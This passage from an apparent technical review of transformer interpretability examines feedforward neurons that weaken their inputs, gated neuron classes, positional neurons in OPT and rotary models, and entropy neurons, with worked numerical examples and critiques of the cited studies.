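The stream at " weather" starts as a representation of " weather" and has to end as a prediction of the next token. Voita had already studied this change with Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). They found that in a left-to-right language model, information about the input token fades from layer to layer while the prediction of the next token forms. They compared whole layers, so they did not show how the information gets lost.

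Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream represents " weather" and the second represents whatever helps to predict the next token. The stream starts at $(2, 0)$. If the layers add $(0, 6)$, it ends at $(2, 6)$. The trace of " weather" is still 2, but the vector is now more than three times as long, so after normalisation the trace is less than a third as large as it would have been at the start. This is implicit loss, in which later additions outweigh the token's trace without removing it. If some neuron also adds $(-2, 0)$, the stream ends at $(0, 6)$ with no trace of " weather", which is explicit loss.

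Lowering the current token's score is useful in OPT because the model's input and output embeddings are tied. If the layers added nothing, the model would tend to predict that every token repeats.

### What a negative score can show

If output weights pointed in random directions, about half the detectors would give a trigger token a negative score. For the 66B model's 5,351 detectors, that would be about 2,676, with a standard deviation of 37, whereas 80% of them is about 4,280. Some detectors may be near-duplicates, which would increase the uncertainty, but hardly enough to explain a difference of over 40 standard deviations.

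Random directions are a weak baseline, though. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "tea", "milk" and "cup" have the columns $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$. A neuron with output weights $(-1, 0)$ gives all three a score of $-1$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the columns of OPT's output matrix share a component like this, many detectors could give their triggers negative scores that are no lower than those of other tokens. Scoring each detector on the triggers of other detectors would test this. A shared component can't explain the examples in which the triggers are at the bottom of a list of 50,000 tokens, but Voita and colleagues note that the triggers are not always that low.

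One of their examples also suggests that the neurons may instead lower tokens that are unlikely to come next, which usually include the trigger because few words follow themselves. The detector for "he", "him" and "himself" gives its four lowest scores to forms of "his", which are not among its triggers but rarely come straight after "he". The detector for "title" fits both explanations, since it promotes "holder" and "holders" and lowers " title". Words that do repeat, such as "very" or "ha", would help distinguish the two. Their detectors should lower them like any other trigger if the model deletes the current token, but less or not at all if the detectors only predict the next token.

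A neuron can also lower a token's score without removing the information about which token it was. Whenever the "weather" detector fires, it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. A later neuron with input weights along that vector could use it to recognise that the current token is some form of "weather". The difference between " weather" and "Weather" may get lost, because one detector covers both. If a detector subtracts more than was there, it leaves a negative component, which identifies the token as well as a positive one does.

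Voita and colleagues ran no ablation to find out what happens to the token's identity, or to the prediction, without these detectors.

### Comparing input and output weights

A simpler test needs neither trigger tokens nor a vocabulary. It compares the direction that makes a neuron fire with the direction that the neuron adds, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w^{\text{in}}_i, w^{\text{out}}_i) = \frac{w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i}{\lVert w^{\text{in}}_i \rVert\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}_i \rVert}.$$

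In this example, three ReLU neurons have the same input weights, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and no bias. The dot product of these weights with the stream vector $(2, 1)$ is 2, so each neuron has an activation of 2. The last column gives the dot product of the same weights with the new stream, ignoring normalisation.

| What the neuron does | Output weights | Cosine | Stream afterwards | Dot product afterwards |
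|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens what it detects | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| Weakens what it detects | (0, −1) | −0.8 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Writes something unrelated | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (3.6, −0.2) | 2.0 |

When such a neuron fires, it multiplies its own dot product by $1 + w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i$. The weakening neuron multiplies it by 0.2, removing 80% of what it detected. With output weights of $(0, -2)$, the cosine would still be $-0.8$, but the dot product would end at $-1.2$. The cosine gives the direction of the effect, but how much the neuron removes also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

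Two random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream rarely have a cosine beyond $\pm 0.05$, so a cosine of $-0.8$ is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This test can disagree with the one that Voita and colleagues used. Suppose a trigger token has the embedding $(1, 0)$, and a neuron has input weights $(1, 1)$ and output weights $(-1, 1)$. The neuron fires on the token and lowers the token's score, yet the cosine between its input and output weights is zero. The weights have opposite signs in the first coordinate and the same sign in the second, so their products cancel.

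Gurnee and colleagues measured these cosines in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, but didn't interpret them. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) point out in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that, among the neurons that fired often, most had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. In GPT-2, the cosines stayed roughly between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, and the weakening neurons were mostly in the earlier layers, which is consistent with the evidence from detectors in OPT.

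### Gated models show a different pattern

Gerstner and Schütze centred their 2025 study of gated neurons in 12 models on the cosine. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, and its output weights can be similar to either, both or neither, which gives six classes. In the table, "same line" means similar or opposite, because the sign of the comparison with the gate has no meaning on its own. The words come from six neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B, which the researchers picked for their clear vocabulary projections.

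| Class | Output and linear input weights | Output and gate weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | similar | same line | "review" |
| Conditional strengthening | similar | unrelated | "well", as in "Oh, well" |
| Weakening | opposite | same line | "again" |
| Conditional weakening | opposite | unrelated | "these", as in "these days" |
| Proportional change | unrelated | same line | "when" |
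| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | "there" |

In a Llama model, about a quarter of all neurons fell into one of the first five classes, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half did. More than 80% of these were conditional strengthening neurons. Across the models, the median cosine between linear input and output weights was highest in the early-middle layers and fell below zero later. Weakening neurons were mostly in the last few layers, though some models, including OLMo, also had many conditional weakening neurons somewhat earlier. The first layer differed from model to model. Neurons classed as orthogonal output often leaned slightly towards strengthening or weakening too, so the class sizes depend on the cutoffs between classes.

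The gate weights of most neurons are nearly at right angles to the linear input weights, but the two can still respond to the same thing. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, yet both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron with these two input vectors has a clearly positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, so it checks for $(1, 1)$ twice and is less likely to activate by accident. In the "well" neuron, for example, both input vectors respond to signs that "well" is coming.

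Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early strengthening neurons enrich the representation of a concept, for instance by adding "Dublin" where they detect "Ireland". The cosines are well below 1, so a strengthening neuron can add related information rather than just repeat its input. Late weakening neurons might remove attributes that the next token doesn't require. These are interpretations of weights, which the researchers planned to test with ablations.

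The early layers of gated models seem to strengthen what they detect, while OPT's early detectors weaken it. But the two findings concern very different sets of neurons. Detectors make up only 0.2% of the neurons in OPT 66B, so all of them could weaken their triggers while most of the other early neurons strengthen their inputs. To compare the models directly, one could run the detector test on a gated model, with a threshold for firing, and compute the cosines of the detectors alone. One could also compute the cosine for every neuron in OPT, which requires only the published weights.

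Gerstner and Schütze returned to the subject in 2026 with Hilal AlQuabeh and Kentaro Inui, in *Weakening Neurons*. In the subtitle, they credit weakening neurons with an "outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, the paper again classifies neurons as strengthening or weakening by the cosine between their input and output weights. It also accounts for the sign of the gate and uses mismatched pairs of input and output weights for comparison. Mismatched pairs are a more realistic baseline than random directions, and the 80% figure for OPT has no such baseline.

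### When the sign of a gated neuron misleads

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both in a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds its output weights with their signs flipped. Anyone who projected those weights without checking the sign of the activation would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

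The "again" neuron from the table, in OLMo-7B's final layer, has output weights that point towards "again" and two input vectors that point away from it. These weights suggest that the neuron responds to evidence against "again" by promoting "again". They also suggest that its activation is mostly positive, because the two input vectors are so similar that their dot products with the neuron's input should usually have the same sign.

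Gerstner and Schütze (2026) tested this on 20 million tokens of text with *GLUScope*, a tool that shows how often each combination of signs occurs for a neuron, with the strongest examples of each. For one neuron, the gate product was positive and the linear product negative in 67.7% of cases, so the activation was negative and the neuron pushed against predicting "again". The strongest examples usually came before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

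Both products were negative in 17.3% of cases. Swish is then slightly negative too, so the activation was positive. The strongest of these examples occurred where "again" was plausible, such as after "once". The stream already favoured "again" there, and the neuron strengthened it further, although its weights put it in the weakening class. These are also the contexts that make the neuron's role easiest to understand. An older tool that lists only the largest activations would not have shown these examples, because their activations are smaller than those with an open gate.

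Gerstner and Schütze also found that neurons with lower cosines have their gates open more often. This resembles the pattern in GPT-2, where neurons that fire often tend to have opposed input and output weights. OPT's token detectors don't fit this pattern well, because they fire rarely but their outputs still oppose the tokens that trigger them. They may be an exception, or their output weights may oppose those tokens without opposing their input weights as a whole.

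### Training matches output weights to input weights

Oh and colleagues studied ungated neurons more systematically. They trained GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on educational web text, with at least three random starts for each size, and also measured several published models. They mainly used what they call the effective reader instead of the raw input weights. This is the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the neuron's activation fastest, averaged over a sample of text. It accounts for the slope of GELU and the normalisation before the block. A neuron is "opposed" if the dot product of this direction with its output weights is negative, which means that its output moves the stream against the changes that activate it.

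In the 405M models, 83.2% of neurons were opposed, compared with half at initialisation. Among the 16 neurons with the largest absolute dot products in each layer of 4,096, 98.5% were opposed. In the two larger sizes, the raw weights gave the same sign as the effective reader for 96–99% of neurons, so the test on raw weights works well without a gate.

If about five in six of all neurons in an ungated model oppose their own input direction, the 80% figure for OPT's detectors may reflect typical neuron behaviour rather than a specialised removal mechanism. The comparison is loose, because OPT is a different model and Voita and colleagues compared output weights with tokens. But the cosines of OPT's other early neurons would be a better baseline for the detectors than a 50% chance.

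The opposed neurons also appear in similar layers to those in OPT. In smaller models with four to twelve layers, opposition grew stronger from the first layer to just before the middle. Almost no early neurons were strengthening, but between a quarter and a half were in the second half of the layers. Tied embeddings can't be the whole explanation, since the 405M models have separate input and output embeddings.

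#### Gated models again

Averaging over text can change the result for a gated model. In the early layers of OLMo-1B, the raw weights indicate strengthening, as in the 2025 study of gated models, but the effective direction does not. By the effective measure, the strongest pairs are opposed in nearly every layer and strengthening only in the last, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern suggested by the weights of gated models.

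A conditional strengthening neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose the dot product of its linear input and output weights is 0.8, and its gate weights are at right angles to its output weights. Its effect on small changes in its linear input is then 0.8 times the gate value after Swish. On tokens with a gate product of 2, this is $0.8 \times 1.76 = 1.41$, so the neuron strengthens the change. On tokens with a gate product of $-1$, it is $0.8 \times (-0.27) = -0.22$, a slight weakening. If one token in ten has a gate product of 2 and the other nine have $-1$, the average effect is $-0.05$. The neuron would count as opposed even though it strongly strengthens its input whenever its gate is open.

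Neurons with higher cosines have open gates less often, at least in OLMo-7B, so this could affect many of the neurons that appear strengthening based on their weights. It may explain part of the disagreement between the gated models and OPT. It also makes the average an unreliable measure of what a rarely active gated neuron does when it detects something. An average over only the tokens on which the gate is open would measure that better.

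#### The re-pairing test

Opposed weights could in principle be a side effect of how all the input weights and all the output weights happen to lie in the stream. To rule this out, Oh and colleagues kept both sets of vectors and changed only which output vector belonged to which neuron. For each version they computed a matrix $J$, which gives the change in the feedforward block's output for a small change in the stream, and measured how symmetric it is:

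$$C(J) = \frac{\sum_{jk} J_{jk} J_{kj}}{\sum_{jk} J_{jk}^2}.$$

The score $C$ is 1 if $J$ is symmetric and $-1$ if swapping rows and columns reverses every sign. If a block has three neurons, and each responds to a different axis of a three-dimensional stream and pushes back along that axis, then $J$ has $-1$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $C$ is 1. If each neuron instead has the output vector of the next, and the last has that of the first, a change along axis 1 produces a push along axis 2, but a change along axis 2 produces none along axis 1. $C$ is now 0, although the sets of input and output vectors are the same.

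Every trained model scored higher than all 999 of its random re-pairings, whereas untrained models scored within the range of theirs. Combining the input weights of one training run with the output weights of another gave scores close to chance. Each model therefore learned its own pairing. The evidence for opposition comes from the sign of the dot products and from a separate analysis of the whole block, in which most layers of the 405M models opposed changes in most directions. The score alone isn't enough to establish opposition, because three neurons that all strengthened their own axis would also score 1.

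In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons acting on their own input directions. The rest came from pairs of neurons in which each writes along the direction the other responds to. A cosine computed one neuron at a time leaves out these pairs, so a neuron with a cosine near zero could still belong to a group of neurons that together weaken what they detect.

Oh and colleagues also shuffled the output vectors among neurons partway through training and let training continue. Each output vector turned towards the one its new neuron had in an undisturbed run, while the input weights barely moved. When they shuffled the input weights instead, it was again the output vectors that adjusted. A likely reason is that a neuron's output vector changes only in response to the tokens on which the neuron is active, and the input weights determine which tokens those are.

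The shuffled models recovered most of their performance long before the old pairing re-formed. After the three earliest of the four shuffles, prediction loss returned fully to normal, but the output vectors leveled off at a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with those of the undisturbed run. So the exact pairing is one of several that work equally well.

In five GPT-2 runs, the strongest pairs in every layer except the layers at the ends of the network became opposed within a few hundred training steps, when their dot products were only a few percent of their final size. Opposition also depends on word order. Small models trained on web text, stories, news or books all developed it. Models trained on the same web tokens in random order did not, although their output weights still matched their input weights better than chance. With random order, only token frequencies help to predict the next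 token. The researchers don't know which property of ordered text matters.

### What interventions show about removal

If opposed neurons mainly remove the current token, changing them should affect how much of the token remains. Oh and colleagues split each neuron's output weights into a part along its effective input direction and a part perpendicular to it. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the prediction loss began to depend on the part along the input direction. This is better evidence than a negative cosine because it shows that the opposing component affects the model's predictions, though it doesn't show that the component does so by removing tokens.

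They also reversed the output weights of the opposed neurons, so that the neurons strengthened what they would normally weaken. The model's predictions shifted towards common tokens. If these neurons mainly stopped the current token from being predicted again, we would expect the model to start repeating itself. However, a badly disturbed model may fall back on common tokens whatever the cause, so the shift is weak evidence for any particular role. Reversing a neuron also changes the stream twice as much as switching it off. If a neuron normally adds $-2$ along some direction, switching it off changes the stream by 2 and reversing it by 4.

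To see where the additions have their effect, they examined every neuron in three 405M models. About seven in ten neurons oppose their own input direction, influence neurons in the following layers, and change the next-token scores by less than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. For example, if the top token leads by 2, such a neuron changes the scores by less than 0.5. Only one neuron in twelve exceeds this limit, and five out of six of those are in the last quarter of the layers.

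For most neurons, then, opposition works through later layers, which vocabulary projections leave out. After four layers, interference from other layers has also reduced its effect to about three fifths of what it would otherwise be, and after twelve layers to a fifth. A negative score for " weather" in an early layer of OPT may therefore have little direct effect on its final probability, and matter mainly for what the next few layers detect.

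Weights can indicate how strongly one component affects another without showing whether it helps or hinders. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured how the effect of later components changes when an earlier one is switched off or its output is reversed. The change was larger when the earlier component's output direction matched a later one's input direction more closely, compared with 2,000 random alternatives, with a correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in every model family. But the measure of the match has no sign, and the paper claims only that the weights can be used to predict the size of the interaction.

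There is firm evidence that training gives most neurons in ungated models output weights that oppose what activates them, and that the loss depends on this component. In gated models, whether a neuron opposes or reinforces what activates it also depends on the state of the gate, so a cosine between weights isn't enough to determine it. The claim that OPT's detectors delete a token's identity is still an inference from their weights. The missing experiment is to remove only the part of each detector's output that points against its triggers, while keeping the part that promotes likely next tokens. If these neurons do delete the token's identity, probes should then recover the token from later layers more accurately than before.

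## Finding neurons that track position

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues found some neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. This led them to search the OPT models for all neurons whose firing depends on position.

Such neurons can exist from the first layer because OPT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes this design as a table with one row for every position up to a fixed maximum. Leaving normalisation aside, a first-layer neuron's dot product with the stream is the sum of a part from the tokens and a part from the position. If the position part varies much more than the token part, position alone determines whether the neuron fires.

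### The test for a positional neuron

The researchers used texts of exactly 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics and Codeparrot, so every position occurred equally often. They recorded how often each neuron fired at each position and computed the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much knowing the position reduces the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires:

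$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $T$ is 2,048, $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $p$, and $f$ is its firing frequency over all positions. The first term in the brackets compares how often the neuron fires at position $p$ with how often it fires overall, and the second compares how often it doesn't fire. The two terms add up to zero if $f_p$ equals $f$ and to a positive number otherwise. Dividing the sum by $T$ gives the average over positions. A neuron counts as positional if $I$ is above 0.05.

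The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, even in the appendix that derives the formula. With natural logarithms, scores are in nats and the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With base 2, scores are in bits, the maximum is 1, and the cut-off equals about 0.035 nats. The scores below are in nats unless stated otherwise.

Suppose a neuron always fires at the first 1,024 positions and never afterwards, so its overall frequency is 0.5. At each early position, the first term is $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$ and the second is zero. At each later position these values are swapped, so the neuron's score is 0.69, the maximum.

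Now suppose the neuron fires at the first 10 positions of every text and nowhere else. Its overall frequency is $10/2{,}048 \approx 0.0049$. The first 10 positions contribute 5.3 each and the other 2,038 only 0.0049 each, so the average is 0.03. The neuron fails the test, although position completely determines when it fires. Its score in bits, 0.045, is also too low. To pass, it would have to fire at least at the first 18 positions with natural logarithms, or the first 12 with base 2. The test therefore misses some neurons of the kind that prompted the search.

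It also lets through neurons that depend mostly on the text. A neuron that fires on 34% of tokens in the first half of each text and 66% in the second half scores 0.052, even though knowing a token's position removes less than a tenth of the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires.

The number of texts matters too, because chance alone makes the frequencies differ from one position to the next. A neuron that fires at random on half of all tokens would score about 0.05 with ten texts and about 0.0005 with a thousand.

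Some words are more common at certain positions. Program files often begin with import statements, so a neuron that responds to these would fire more at early positions if each text starts at the beginning of a file. Voita and colleagues compared the three kinds of text and found that the clearest positional neurons behave the same way in all of them. A stricter check would be to start the same text at different points, so that the same words appear at different positions.

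### Four firing patterns

The researchers then sorted the positional neurons by how their firing frequency changes along the text. The examples in the table are invented.

| Pattern | Firing frequency along the text | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | Rises and falls repeatedly | On for 256 positions, off for the next 256, and so on | 0.69 |
| Both extremes | Stays at 0 in one stretch and at 1 in another, without oscillating | Off up to position 1,024, then on | 0.69 |
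| One extreme | Stays at 0 or at 1 in some stretch, but never reaches the other | Off up to position 1,024, then on for 40% of tokens | 0.16 |
| Other | Depends on position but never stays at 0 or 1 | Rises steadily from 20% to 80% | 0.06 |

The oscillating example and the one below it have the same score because the formula ignores the order of the positions. Telling them apart requires looking at the whole curve.

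Each pattern has a strong and a weak form. For the patterns in the top three rows, the frequency over the relevant ranges of positions is exactly 0 or 1 in the strong form and only close to 0 or 1 in the weak form. For the pattern in the last row, the strong form is one where the frequency at one position is a good predictor of the frequency at the next, so the plotted curve is a thin line rather than a thick band.

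Whether a strongly oscillating neuron fires depends only on position. A neuron that reaches only one extreme depends on both position and the words. In the example, position keeps the neuron from firing in the first half of the text, and after that, whether it fires depends on the words.

### Ten neurons that cover every position

The second layer of the 125M model has ten strongly oscillating neurons. Each fires in several separate ranges of positions. The ranges are similar across neurons but shifted by different amounts, so that together the neurons cover all 2,048 positions and none is redundant.

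A smaller invented example shows how neurons like these can identify a position.

- Neuron A fires at positions 1–100 and 301–400.
- Neuron B fires at positions 101–200 and 401–500.
- Neuron C fires at positions 201–300 and 501–600.
- Neuron D fires at every position after 300.

If A is on, the position could be in either of two ranges, and whether D is on shows which. Four neurons can therefore divide 600 positions into six blocks. Voita and colleagues think the small OPT models determine absolute position this way, by combining oscillating neurons with neurons such as D that fire on one side of a boundary.

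The position vectors could explain the neat spacing more simply than a division of labour among the neurons. Suppose two coordinates of these vectors are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ grows steadily with position. A ReLU neuron with input weights $(1, 0)$ and no bias fires for half of each cycle. One with weights $(0, 1)$ has the same pattern a quarter of a cycle later, and other weights give other shifts. The original transformer used fixed position vectors made of sines and cosines. OPT learned its vectors in training, so testing this explanation would require checking the published weights for waves of the right length.

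The evidence that these neurons work as a group is how well their ranges fit together. The researchers didn't switch any of them off to test whether later layers lose information about position.

### Why larger models have no oscillating neurons

Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in the OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, while the larger models have none. Between 13B and 66B, neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and neurons that reach only one become more common. The 350M model has positional neurons but no dead ones.

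Voita and colleagues conclude that small models encode absolute position more precisely than larger ones, which probably rely on "something more meaningful". They connect this with another group's finding that absolute position encoding makes it harder for models to generalise to longer reasoning problems.

However, the OPT models also differ in how many weight updates they had. Meta trained them all on about 180 billion tokens, but the OPT paper lists bigger batches for the bigger models. A batch had half a million tokens for the 125M model, a million for 1.3B and 2.7B, and two or four million from 6.7B upwards. The models below 6.7B therefore had at least 180,000 updates, and the larger ones had at most 90,000.

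In the same study, Voita and colleagues trained new 125M-parameter models on OpenWebText, a 3-billion-token collection of web pages, and examined the positional neurons after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. They found strong positional patterns each time, but oscillating neurons appeared only after 300,000 batches. They conclude that models need longer training to learn absolute position.

The published models fit the same explanation. Those with at least 180,000 updates have oscillating neurons, and those with 90,000 or fewer have none. Large models might lack these neurons because they had too few updates, not because they rely less on absolute position. But the number of updates can't explain everything, because the 66B model had twice as many as the 13B model, and of the two, only the 66B model lost the neurons with both extremes. Training a small model with four-million-token batches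 would help separate the effects of size and updates.

All OPT models have learned position vectors, so these vectors alone can't explain the differences between model sizes. They may still be necessary for oscillating neurons to form.

Within each model, positional patterns become more and then less prominent twice, once in roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest, where they are weaker. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position to detect short word sequences and later to draw on longer contexts. The early stage would fit Busigin and Pinter's suggestion that attention in models with position vectors must first identify the previous token.

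### Position without position vectors

A transformer can learn about token positions even if it isn't given them. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without position encodings. The largest had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same model with learned position vectors.

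They then trained a small network to predict which of 1,024 positions a token held from the model's internal vectors. After the first layer, its predictions were no better than chance. They were clearly better within four layers, and by the middle of the model they were about as accurate as those for the model with position vectors. The predictions were less precise for tokens later in the text.

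Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model in effect counts the tokens that each token can attend to. In these models, the causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens, so this count grows with position. In support of this, a model without the mask failed when it had no position encoding, with a perplexity of 147 instead of about 4.

To see how counting could work, suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, and a certain coordinate is 1 for the begin-of-text token and 0 for every other token. At position $n$ the head's output in that coordinate is $1/n$. Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron with an input weight of 1 and a bias of $-0.01$ fires while $1/n$ is above 0.01, up to position 99. With both signs reversed, it fires from position 101 onwards. The signal also changes more slowly at later positions, falling by 0.009 between positions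 10 and 11 but by only a millionth between 1,000 and 1,001. This may be why predictions became less precise later in the text.

Voita and colleagues suspected that these models encode position through positional neurons. To test this, they trained two 125M models for 300,000 batches, one with position vectors and one without. The model without position vectors also had many strong positional neurons, including some that fire only before or after a certain position, but none that oscillate. This would be expected if the neurons depend on a signal like $1/n$, which only falls as the position $n$ increases. A single threshold on such a signal can separate early positions from late ones but can't make a neuron switch on and off repeatedly.

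The experiment supports part of their explanation. Feedforward blocks work on one position at a time, so attention has to provide the count. The neurons can then turn this gradual signal into clear ranges. It is unknown whether the model needs the neurons for this, because the study includes only one pair of models and no ablation.

Other signals could carry the position. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small models on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. After the first attention layer, vectors at neighbouring positions were usually more similar than vectors at more distant positions, even in models with random weights. This is probably because neighbouring positions average nearly the same earlier tokens.

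Zuo and colleagues argue against an earlier theory that a token's position is encoded in the variance of its vector's coordinates, which shrinks as attention averages over more tokens. In their trained models, this variance was often a poor guide to token order, and in one example the last layer reversed the order. Their inputs were short (32 tokens in the experiment that predicted position from the vectors), and they didn't look at individual neurons, so it is unclear which signal positional neurons would use over 2,048 positions.

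### The objection to key-value memories

Positional neurons are the main reason Voita and colleagues doubt that feedforward layers are key-value memories, which match patterns in the text and favour likely next tokens. A strong positional neuron fires in the same ranges of positions whether the text is code, maths or an encyclopedia article, and its output weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

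The claim about output weights is the weaker part of this objection. The study reports no measurement to support it, such as a comparison with lists of tokens from random vectors. Geva and colleagues had found that their neurons' top tokens began to match the next word only in layer 11 of 16. Many positional neurons are in early layers, where neurons of any kind often have unreadable lists. A positional neuron might also work through later attention blocks, as Gurnee and colleagues found for some neurons in GPT-2, in which case its output weights need not favour particular words.

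The objection about input weights is harder to answer. Position is part of the input, since OPT's residual stream contains a position vector, and input weights can match this vector just as they match a token's embedding. A defender could therefore count position as a pattern, but this weakens the theory. If any input can count as a pattern, the formula alone makes every feedforward neuron a key-value memory, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim worth testing was that neurons respond to patterns in text, and neurons that respond to position regardless of the text are counterexamples.

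Geva and colleagues found a text pattern for every neuron they examined, but they sampled only ten neurons per layer, so they were likely to miss a rare type. Only ten of the 3,072 neurons in the second layer of OPT 125M oscillate strongly, and a random sample of ten would contain none of them 97% of the time. The students who labelled the passages were also looking for similarities in the text, so they could easily have missed that all the passages for one neuron ended at similar positions.

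The objection therefore refutes the view that all feedforward neurons are key-value memories of text. It doesn't affect the evidence that many neurons in later layers respond to patterns in text and promote words that fit those patterns. The exception is more serious the more positional neurons there are and the more the model relies on them.

### Positional neurons in other models

Researchers had found units that track position in translation models before the work on OPT. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranked the units of these models by importance and measured how much of each unit's variance is explained by a word's position in the sentence. Many of the top units tracked position. The paper suggests that a few units are enough to represent a property as simple as position, while information about the current token is often spread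 over many.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual-information test to GPT-2, which also has learned position vectors, and found a similar variety of patterns. The neurons were concentrated in the first three layers, and some recurred in models trained from different random starts. They found this somewhat surprising, because the position vectors could have provided whatever these neurons add. Information about position is available before any neuron acts. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* examines position features in the sum of GPT-2 small's token and position vectors. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a few active features.

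#### Rotary position encoding

Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts inside attention instead of adding a position vector to the stream. An attention head takes the dot product of the current position's query vector with the key vector of each position it can attend to, and gives more weight to positions with larger dot products. RoPE first rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their positions. If the angle is $\theta$ per position, a query at position 50 and a key at position 47 end up with a relative rotation of $3\theta$, the same as for positions 100 and 97. Position therefore affects the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens.

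Real models use many rotation speeds at once. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma 7B uses the fastest rotations to build attention patterns based on position. Since attention can handle relative position without feedforward neurons, one might expect rotary models to have few or no positional neurons.

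Attention scores in these models still depend on absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what the distance between tokens explains. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share was 30% at the first five positions, 8% at the next seven and about 1% or less beyond the fiftieth. They found a similar decline in Qwen and Mistral models.

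Ruscio and colleagues trace the effect to the causal mask and the residual stream. The mask contributes because softmax divides by a sum over all available tokens, which has more terms at later positions. The residual stream contributes because the first token can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same token, its vector is always the same, and later positions can use it as a fixed reference. Replacing the begin-of-text embedding in Llama removed 40% of the residual stream's contribution at the first five positions.

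The residual stream may contain position information well beyond the first tokens. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the vectors at each position over 32,000 texts, so that differences in content largely cancelled out. In variants of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages after the first layer. By layer 7, positions throughout the 2,048-token window had clearly distinct averages.

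Dong and colleagues then removed the position-specific part of the first four tokens' vectors in attention. This raised the rotary model's perplexity from 6 to over 1,000, while removing the same part at positions 4–256 hardly changed perplexity. Later positions therefore seem to depend on the first few as anchors. These results are compatible with those of Ruscio and colleagues, because the stream can contain information about position that has little effect on attention scores.

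*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tested encoders, which have no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Probes explained at most 32% of the variance in absolute position in any layer of the rotary version, but over 80% in every layer except the last of the version with absolute position vectors. This fits the conjecture by Haviv and colleagues that the causal mask is what lets a model work out position on its own.

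The closest thing to positional neurons in a rotary model comes from a sparse autoencoder. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track the distance from the start of the text, and the researchers compare these to position neurons. Others track the distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence, mostly before layer 10. But all of these features are directions in the residual stream, which any number of neurons and attention heads could have produced. The researchers found them by rank correlation, which picks up steady increases or decreases but would miss a feature that oscillates many times.

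No one seems to have published a count of positional feedforward neurons in a model with rotary encoding. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia 160M, which uses rotary encoding for part of each attention vector, but they describe position neurons only in GPT-2.

The test would need little change. In a gated model, one could treat a positive activation as firing. Reversing the sign of a neuron's activation would then swap "on" and "off" without changing the mutual information, though the choice of zero as the threshold would still matter. Texts of 2,048 tokens would be a poor choice, because position affects attention in rotary models mostly near the start of a text. With texts of 256 tokens, a neuron that fires only at the first 10 positions would score 0.16 instead of 0.03 and easily pass.

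## Finding neurons whose effect the word lists do not show

Some neurons besides the positional ones also have unreadable vocabulary projections. A neuron with an unreadable projection may do very little, or it may have a strong effect that a list of top tokens leaves out. Some neurons act through the final normalisation. Others shift nearly every token's score a little, or change what later attention heads attend to.

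### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium. Training penalised large weights, so they should persist only if they improve the predictions. One neuron in the last layer had the 15th-largest weights, yet it changed the differences between tokens' scores less than any other neuron in the model. It also can't act through later layers, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it.

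When the researchers fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, the correct token's rank hardly changed, but the entropy of the prediction rose. Entropy is $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. They called this neuron an entropy neuron.

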